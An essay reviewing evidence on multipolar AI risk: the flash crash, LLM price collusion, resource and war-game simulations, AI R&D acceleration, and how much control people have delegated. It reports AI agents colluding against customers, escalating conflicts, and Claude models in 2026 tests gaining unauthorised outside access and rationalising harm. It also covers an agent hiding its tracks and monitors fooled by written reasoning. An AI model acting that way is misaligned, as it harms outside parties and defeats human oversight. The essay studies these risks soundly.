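Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 15. A rival 10 days behind has its defence ready on day 25 and survives, but one 20 days behind wouldn't be ready until day 35, which is too late. The model assumes that the systems cannot avoid conflict by bargaining, so it doesn't cover whether the survivors would join forces against people.

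A reader of Ruthenis's essay suggested that partly aligned AIs would form a coalition around human interests, as the Allies did around democracy in the Second World War, and that misaligned AIs would form an opposing one. Another recent argument is that misaligned AIs would be like criminals, whom a mostly law-abiding society can contain. This holds only if there are enough aligned AIs and attack isn't much easier than defence. Companies could then learn from mistakes in one system before building the next. A runaway lead would also be less likely if training each successor took months.

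But a stable balance could leave Critch's problem unsolved, because competition could still gradually favour AIs that spend nothing on people. Agreements might relieve some of this pressure without merging everyone into a single system. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to share some future resources while neither knows which of them will dominate. AI would help each side commit to the deal, and third parties would help enforce it. Governments could negotiate this before anyone builds superintelligence, so people would be party to it from the start. They would still need aligned systems to carry it out, because a misaligned superintelligence would have little reason to keep a government's promise.

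## What markets and experiments show about many AI systems acting at once

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive US share prices sharply down and then back up in little more than half an hour. The programs involved in this *flash crash* were much simpler than modern AI. Most seem to have done what their owners set them to do, but together they caused harm that nobody wanted.

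### The flash crash, step by step

Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, investigated the crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' joint report at length and adds an analysis of trading records. The trouble began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Prices were already unusually volatile and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned.

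1. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts that had changed hands in the previous minute. It took no account of the price or of how long the sale would take.
2. High-frequency traders and other short-term traders bought many of the first contracts. Such traders avoid holding much at once. Together they never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000.
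3. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold shares in the index or funds that held them. This carried the fall into the stock market.
4. By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the buy orders still waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

The 9% rule could make the program sell faster when the market was least able to absorb the sales. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program tries to sell 900 in the next. If nervous traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until 40,000 change hands, it tries to sell 3,600, even though no new buyers want to keep them. Falling prices also triggered *stop-loss orders*, standing instructions to sell if a price drops below a set level, and these sales pushed some shares down further.

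An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then halted E-mini trading for five seconds, during which traders could place and cancel orders but the exchange carried none out. When trading resumed, E-mini prices steadied and soon began to recover. The halt applied only to the E-mini, and many individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

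Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders traded in the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before it, so their programs had not malfunctioned. The selling program also followed its instructions, but the fund presumably would not have accepted just any price, so the program would do worse on a stricter test of alignment. A smarter program might have detected the lack of buyers and waited.

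The outside rule worked because it took effect within seconds and applied to every trader in that market. In Critch's flash war, automated threats of retaliation set off a real war, and there is no exchange that could halt it. The crash is therefore good evidence that automated systems can create a crisis faster than people can respond, but weak evidence that the crisis would be permanent.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

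*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures of groups of AI systems by the systems' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate. *Miscoordination* happens when systems with the same goal fail to work together. *Conflict* happens when systems with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. *Collusion* is cooperation where people want competition, as between sellers. The two firms that dropped human review count as a conflict under this definition, although neither was hostile.

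The flash crash doesn't fit any of these descriptions. Hammond and colleagues attribute it to how the trading programs were connected and reacted to each other, which can cause trouble whatever their goals.

A driving experiment illustrates miscoordination. Researchers trained one version of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and another to pull over to the left, following an Indian convention. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated encounters, while versions without this extra training failed in only 2. Each specialised model did what its training had taught it. Since everyone wants the ambulance to get through, a road authority could solve the problem by choosing one side.

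Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to reduce miscoordination. But they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as AI improves, because more capable systems are better at pursuing goals that differ from what other people want. They also argue that aligning each system with its own principal cannot prevent conflict between principals with different interests.

### German petrol stations

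The best real-world evidence of collusion comes from Germany, where AI pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how it affected the stations' margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices). Stations didn't announce when they adopted the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices, such as more changes per day or faster reactions to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such changes appeared within four weeks of each other. About a fifth of stations met this test.

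Well-run stations might be more likely both to buy new software and to earn good margins. To separate the software's effect from that of good management, the researchers compared brands, since a brand's headquarters can help all its stations adopt new technology for reasons that have little to do with any one station.

Two members of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarised the results in an article with the same title. Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, and much more where a station had local competitors than where it had none. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if every station adopted the software, compared with areas where none did, but didn't rise if only some adopted it. Weaker competition is a more likely explanation than better predictions of demand, which should also have helped stations without competitors.

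An earlier version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), found that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the programs. By then stations were more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The delay suggests that the programs gradually learned that undercutting doesn't pay.

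A price cut is less profitable when rivals react quickly. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres of fuel an hour at a margin of 10 cents a litre, earning €100 an hour. One cuts its margin to 8 cents, attracts more drivers and sells 1,600 litres an hour, earning €128. Once the other station matches the cut, both sell 1,000 litres again and earn €80 an hour. If the rival takes ten hours to react, the station that cut its price gains €280, which it then takes 14 hours at the lower margin to lose. If the rival's software reacts in five minutes, the gain is about €2.33 and is lost seven minutes later.

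The software apparently benefited station owners at drivers' expense, and a disclosure rule may have helped. Since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change in real time, partly because regulators worried about collusion and wanted drivers to be able to find cheap petrol. The same data let pricing software track every rival's prices. Clark and Ershov point out that a company that adopts such software on its own would not break competition law in most countries, because authorities look for explicit communication between competitors.

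The researchers could not observe adoption directly, and they know of no direct evidence that any brand or software company behaved illegally. They also don't know whether competing stations bought the same product. If they did, its supplier might have coordinated their prices through shared data, and the case would be weaker evidence about what independent systems learn.

### Language models that set high prices

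Older pricing algorithms need a long training period before they can collude. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether general-purpose language models would collude without special training. In each run, two AI agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own firm's long-run profit. Each agent could see both firms' past prices and its own firm's sales, and could leave notes for itself. The agents could not communicate, and the researchers never mentioned collusion or told an agent that its rival was also an AI.

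The researchers ran GPT-4 agents 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One set repeated a warning not to do anything to undermine profit, and the other included a reminder that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Under the first set, the two firms together earned nearly as much as a single owner of both could have, and some of their prices were higher than such an owner would have chosen.

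In early 2026 the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The averages below come from the last 50 rounds:

| | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive level | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, reminded that low prices sell more | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| The same reminder, plus a preference for earlier profit | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, with profit stressed | 1.79 | 27.2 |
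| One owner of both firms | 1.92 | 33.8 |

Telling agents to prefer earlier profit made almost no difference to collusion. It should have made collusion harder, because an agent that cares less about the future has less to fear from retaliation. Agents with this instruction even wrote about price wars more often, perhaps because any mention of the future made them think about it.

Fish and colleagues tested whether fear of price wars affected the agents' decisions by going back to earlier points in the runs and replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is stronger evidence than the agents' own explanations, which may not reflect how they choose.

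Models seem to need some ability before they can collude, but greater ability doesn't always make collusion more complete. When the researchers gave each of five models a market to itself, only GPT-4 found the most profitable price, so the weaker models could not yet do the basic job of pricing. Fish and colleagues also cite a study of human managers in which those with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills undercut competitors and earned less. GPT-5.2 still colluded, but it captured only about 43% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion, whereas GPT-4 with the same instructions came close to all of it.

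These agents served their owners if the owners wanted profit and didn't mind how they got it, but a merchant who wanted to compete fairly would have reason to complain. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it replied that it would not. Several merchants could get the same reassurance, use the same kind of model and charge collusive prices without realising it.

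The agents partly escaped the trap that caught the two firms in the human-review example. They met many times and could see each other's choices, so each could expect retaliation for a price cut. This supports Christiano and Shulman's view that capable systems can find ways out of destructive competition, at least when they can watch each other. But customers paid higher prices as a result. Cooperation was also fragile when the firms had different instructions. An agent whose instructions mentioned low prices earned more than a rival whose instructions stressed profit, and the rival lowered its prices in response.

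Communication could make collusion easier. Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models communicated with each other to collude. Giving customers their own AI agents might not protect them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a study by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. Consumers lost out even though the platforms and sellers had made no agreement.

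None of this closely resembles the Production Web. A cartel still needs customers who can pay, while the firms in Critch's story become dangerous once they can do without people. The experiments also provide little evidence about the deals Yudkowsky expects between superintelligences, because the pricing agents coordinated by watching prices rather than reading each other's code, and they did not work together against their owners.

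### Groups that use up what they share

In other experiments, agents that would have gained from cooperating failed to do so. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a set of simulations in which five agents, all running on the same language model, fish a lake, graze animals on a common pasture or limit pollution. Each agent has an incentive to take a lot, but the group has to avoid exhausting the resource.

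Suppose a full lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit. Five fishers can each take 10 tonnes a month forever. If each takes 15 in the first month, 25 tonnes remain and grow to 50. If each then takes 10, which was safe a month earlier, they empty the lake.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, and only the most powerful ever managed the resource sustainably. Even the best kept it going in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents had to communicate to succeed. They also had to agree on limits among themselves, so the results don't show whether an outside authority with the power to set quotas could have rescued the groups that failed.

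An agent that empties the lake also ruins its own future catch, so it is not serving its principal well. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) suggests that the agents may be unable to predict the long-term consequences of what they take. If so, GovSim is stronger evidence for the view that better AI will prevent such disasters than for Critch's argument, in which firms correctly see that holding back alone would hurt them. The models in GovSim are also far behind those of late 2026, so their success rates are a poor guide to what current models would do.

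Hammond and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested what happens when successful strategies spread. Groups of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini agents played a repeated game in which cooperation helps everyone but each agent gains more in the short run by being selfish. Later generations could inherit the strategies that had worked best. Claude groups cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 groups started at around 70% and declined, while Gemini groups often fell below 60%. The models had similar abilities, so the differences probably came from how their developers had trained them to behave.

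This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that developers can build systems that keep cooperating under pressure. But each group contained only one kind of model. Critch's robust processes depend on less scrupulous competitors entering the market and taking over, and a group of only Claude agents has no such competitors. Agents in both experiments were also unable to use their winnings to buy political influence or change the rules of the game, as companies do in the accounts of gradual disempowerment.

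### Simulated wars

Hammond and colleagues describe a military simulation by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which AI agents ran eight countries. All five language models tested escalated in some way, and arms races developed quickly even when conditions were neutral at the start and peaceful options were available. Other researchers have found that language models often respond more aggressively than people in war games.

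It is unclear whether these agents were serving their countries. Starting a needless arms race might suit a government that wanted to dominate its neighbours, but not one that wanted security. The simulations had no real leaders who could clarify what they wanted or overrule the agents. The models may also have imitated the wars in the books and news reports they learned from, so the results may not predict well how a carefully tested military system would behave. Hammond and colleagues add that reliable AI could be better than people at avoiding escalation, because it can consider more information and more possible outcomes.

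The results bear on Shulman's assumption that an AI good enough to run a war would also be good at predicting one. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had newer frontier models make decisions in simulated nuclear crises and concluded that their reasoning was sophisticated. His finding gives the assumption some support, but a model can reason well about deterrence and still recommend a dangerous threat.

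Payne also cites experiments suggesting that people may find a nuclear threat more credible if an automated system would carry it out, because humans then have less power to call it off. A faithful adviser might therefore recommend automation for the very reason that makes it dangerous. Requiring human approval for any nuclear launch would reduce the pressure to automate, if rival governments could verify each other's compliance. Simulations cannot establish how likely such a war is, or whether anyone would survive it.

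### Errors that copies share

People often ask for a second opinion because they expect different reviewers to make different mistakes. Suppose three AI systems check the same work and each misses 5% of serious errors. All three will miss about one serious error in 8,000 if their mistakes are independent, but one in 20 if they are copies with exactly the same blind spots. Testing each system alone would not reveal this difference, because each misses 5% either way, and all of them may be honestly trying to help their principal.

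Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with three wrong answers, two models guessing at random among them would agree a third of the time. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, so shared training may not explain the whole difference. Agreement on these wrong answers was strongest among the largest and most accurate models.

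This weakens the protection that AI advisers would offer, even if all of them were honest and none was trying to cause a war. If several governments asked their advisers whether a military plan was safe, and all the advisers had the same blind spot, the leaders would take their agreement as confirmation that it was.

Errors can also build up as work passes from one system to the next. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or with jokes. At first the model could correctly answer about 96% of factual questions about the articles. By the eighth rewrite this had dropped below 60%, a loss of roughly 6% of what was left with each rewrite. Critch warned that long chains of nearly aligned systems could lose their original purpose in a similar way. But nobody in the experiment checked the rewrites against the original articles,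 and a newsroom that did could correct many of the errors before they spread.

Attackers can exploit shared weaknesses too. In a simulation by Gu and colleagues, described by Hammond and colleagues, a single manipulated image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million AI agents. If every infected agent infected one more at each step, the instructions would reach all million in about 20 steps.

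A regulator could require companies to check important work with different kinds of models, with people, or with simple programs that follow fixed rules. Gradient Institute accepts that this may reduce efficiency and consistency somewhat, so a company under competitive pressure might not do it voluntarily. Variety also made coordination harder in the driving experiment, where models with the same training nearly always cleared the road for the ambulance and models with different training usually blocked it.

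## Evidence on which danger would arrive first

High pessimists expect a misaligned superintelligence before competition has had time to push people aside. They are right about the order if AI improves quickly, if its alignment fails along the way, and if people still hold most of their influence when that happens. There is now some evidence on each point.

### How fast AI research is going

From August to October 2026, a small team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 of its employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

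The main public evidence is an internal index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

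Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found a speed-up since 2023 on three of its four measures. In its best-fitting statistical model, the trend for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer, is two to three times as steep as for other models. Part of the gain was a one-off jump, which needn't lead to further acceleration.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why AI must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two if it has doubled the pace of progress. Suppose computing power and better algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three to double the total to four. But research on algorithms requires both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds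 up, tripling the output takes nine times as much labour. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates a speed-up of roughly tenfold, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

A twelvefold speedup is possible only if the tasks AI doesn't speed up originally took at most a twelfth of the staff's time. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, has argued that a large increase in code doesn't speed up research by the same amount, though some of his colleagues disagree. If coding is half of a researcher's work and AI speeds up nothing else, even instant code would only double the researcher's output.

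Cotra's simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) draws a similar conclusion about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Some well-informed people had expected a much smaller speed-up, including Ryan Greenblatt, who predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

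METR's later results point to judgement as a possible bottleneck. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of public models on tasks relevant to AI research, including longer and more open-ended ones than before. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress remained exponential on some abilities, but that the models were weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked the models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Choosing what to research next also takes judgement. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes the same split among experts: some expect full automation and a rapid acceleration, while others regard AI as one more software tool for researchers.

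Faster AI progress affects which danger would arrive first because many institutions change on schedules that AI does little to shorten. Suppose that, at the old pace, superintelligence would arrive eight years after AI that can replace most workers. At double the pace, the gap would be four years. If the pace started at double and then doubled again each year, the gap would be two years and three months. A country that votes every four years would hold two elections in the first case, one in the second and possibly none in the third. In the third case, pension funds would still own shares and most soldiers would still be human when superintelligence arrived.

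AI could also speed up the slow process. Better systems are easier to adopt, and companies that see their rivals pulling ahead may reorganise in months. Critch's quickest economic story takes less than two years. Still, robots, factories and armies take time to build, so the evidence on speed moderately favours the high pessimists' order. The support would be stronger if METR had found the same acceleration across the industry. The evidence on speed also doesn't show whether the superintelligence would be misaligned, and if an aligned one arrived in 2028, multipolar failure could still follow.

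The warning signs may also come late. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold at twice the fastest pace of progress before AI contributed much to the research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In early November Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Governments that wait for such an announcement would lose some of the time they have to act.

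### Whether current systems do what their principals want

In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their prompts, the models had no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had given them one. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, after a longer investigation, it called the behaviour misaligned.

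Anthropic found that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue, and that they would cause harm to finish a task. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. When investigators reran parts of the incident, the model stopped only if they gave it unambiguous proof.

In all four cases the model was still trying to complete the exercise. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the task. This behavior is closer to Christiano's worry about systems that learn to succeed by whatever means work than to the superintelligence that high pessimists describe, which would pursue aims of its own. The UK AI Security Institute's separate test, in which an agent did hide its tracks, is a worse sign. The four models passed a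 loose test of alignment because they served the people who set the exercise, but they failed a strict one because none of those people wanted an attack on an outside company.

In a simulated version of such a situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were still willing roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. One kind of automated monitor would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it would have accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Honest AI advisers could likewise fail to warn people, since an honest adviser can still believe another system's mistaken account.

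Anthropic mentions a milder case involving competition between companies. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Its owner might have welcomed the profits.

Attempts to fix such behaviour have had some success. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

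In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. Their best methods substantially reduced all ten, and continued to work on a test the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Soares expects AI to help with capabilities long before it helps with alignment, and this result is some evidence against that view. But each of these failures already had a benchmark, and he is most worried about failures that nobody knows how to measure.

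In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) is less encouraging about how widely such fixes work. Lindsey, who leads work at Anthropic on reading models' internal activity, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also warns that people may become less able to catch problems by reading what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Kutasov's results show that some training carries over to new situations, but Lindsey's remark suggests that developers can't yet count on this.

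Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is more optimistic about current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he called most current language models "pretty well aligned". He thought that if he had to choose, he would probably take the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after full reflection over those of a typical person. By then he had also lowered his estimate of the chance that training on text alone would produce a catastrophically misaligned model, from 5–10% to 1–5%.

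He remained very worried about later models. People can still read what current models do, see whether it is wrong and correct it. Nobody has yet had to oversee a system whose work is too complicated for people to judge. He was most concerned about training on long projects in the real world, such as running a business for years, because it would reward a system for gathering money and influence. A system with goals of its own would also have reason to behave well until training ended. In early 2024 he had estimated a 20 to 25% chance of catastrophe from this route. In November 2025 he still considered it the most worrying one and thought developers had barely begun such training.

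Hubinger wrote before the incidents of 2026 came to light, but they don't clearly refute him, because investigators could recognise the failures once they looked. The evidence on alignment therefore doesn't strongly favour either order. Current systems obey well enough for companies to sell and rely on them, which is all gradual disempowerment needs to begin. But the poor generalisation that Lindsey describes is what high pessimists predict, though it is much weaker than the complete failure they expect from a superintelligence.

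### How much control people have given up

Most available data measure how much people use AI, but people can use it heavily without losing influence over what happens. A company that lets AI write its software still has control if its managers understand the software well enough to judge it and the company could afford to go back to writing it without AI. If either condition fails, the company has lost some control.

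Use is growing fast. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he covered. Customers who pay more for AI may be getting more done, and they can usually cancel their subscriptions.

The AI companies themselves have probably delegated more to AI than anybody else. If their staff really work ten times as fast with it, they would find it very hard to stop while competitors carried on. But Anthropic has written that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals in engineering and research. Claude is still much weaker at deciding which problems deserve attention, as senior employees do, than at carrying out tasks that somebody else has specified, as junior employees do. People therefore still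 set the direction. That could change soon. Mowshowitz quotes one extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data that has Claude leading the company's research by the middle of 2027.

Outside the laboratories, call centres are among the first places to look for jobs lost to AI. Revelio Labs (2026) reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who left call centres found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. These workers have lost income, and perhaps bargaining power, but they still have the vote. The decline is also slow enough that employment would take about 36 years to halve at the same rate, though better AI could easily speed that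 up.

Deference to chatbots is harder to measure. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of situational disempowerment, examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but more often in conversations about relationships and other personal matters. One in a thousand would still be a million in a billion conversations, and the rate rose over time. Users also tended to rate conversations with potential for disempowerment more highly. This is more worrying than the rate, because a company that trains its models to please users could unintentionally make the problem worse.

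In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever give superintelligent AI the power to decide for them. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do this and in many cases should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta argued for keeping people in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering free will, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, 2026). He said he wanted AI to remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished letting it govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

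The dispute is about what people intend, and nobody handed over any power. It gives some support to Critch's suspicion that part of the industry would accept handing over power, although wanting wise machines to make decisions is very different from accepting human extinction. Amodei's distinction is also less firm than it sounds. Setting a hospital's budget is a task, and if AI did thousands of such tasks that nobody could check, elected officials might have little left to decide.

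So far, people have delegated a great deal of work and seem to have kept most of their ability to take it back. This favours the high pessimists' order only moderately, because a loss of political influence would appear late in job figures, and a country could become dependent on AI well before anyone tried to do without it.

### How researchers have compared the scenarios

In 2021, before chatbots were widespread, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett published *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They invited 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The scenarios included takeover by a single superintelligence, both parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, war and deliberate misuse.

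No scenario came out clearly ahead in the survey. The respondents disagreed widely, had little confidence in their own answers and gave considerable weight to scenarios that were not on the list. MIRI's leaders, who were nearly certain about one route, were therefore unusual even among people who worked on these risks. But the respondents were asked what was likely to cause the catastrophe, not what would come first. They also came from a small field in which many people had read the same essays.

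More recent comparisons are mostly individual estimates, and they reach opposite conclusions. In 2024, Critch rated the slow route more likely than an early loss of control, while *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* considered the disempowerment of everyone much less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Neither estimate accounts for METR's findings of November 2026.

### Observations that would favour each order

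Over the next few years, several developments could make one order much more plausible than the other:

| | Misaligned superintelligence first | Gradual loss of control first |
|---|---|---|
| **AI research** | Several companies accelerate, and AI becomes good at choosing what to research | Progress levels off at systems that can replace most office workers |
| **Alignment** | Models trained on long projects hide goals of their own | New models keep behaving well in unfamiliar situations, even where they could gain power |
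| **Work and income** | Most people keep their jobs until AI research is almost fully automatic | Wages shrink as a share of income and tax revenue for many years |
| **Reversibility** | Companies and governments can still withdraw AI systems that they dislike | They try to withdraw them and find that they cannot afford to |

How much AI speeds up researchers may be the easiest of these to investigate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes careful interviews and data collection at AI companies, and its author would expect superintelligence substantially sooner if the speed-up turned out to be much higher than he thought. Taking the same measurements at a second company would help show whether METR's result is specific to Anthropic.

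For alignment, Hubinger recommends deliberately building small models with the faults that long projects might produce, so that researchers can study those faults before they appear in real products. If ordinary training reliably removed them, the high pessimists' first premise would look weaker. Good behaviour in ordinary use would be less informative than such a result, particularly as models get better at recognising tests.

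Job losses alone would not show that the slow process was already well advanced, because people would keep the influence that counts most if their governments could still tax the machines and switch them off. It would be much stronger evidence if a government tried to restrict AI in its tax office or army and had to give up within weeks.
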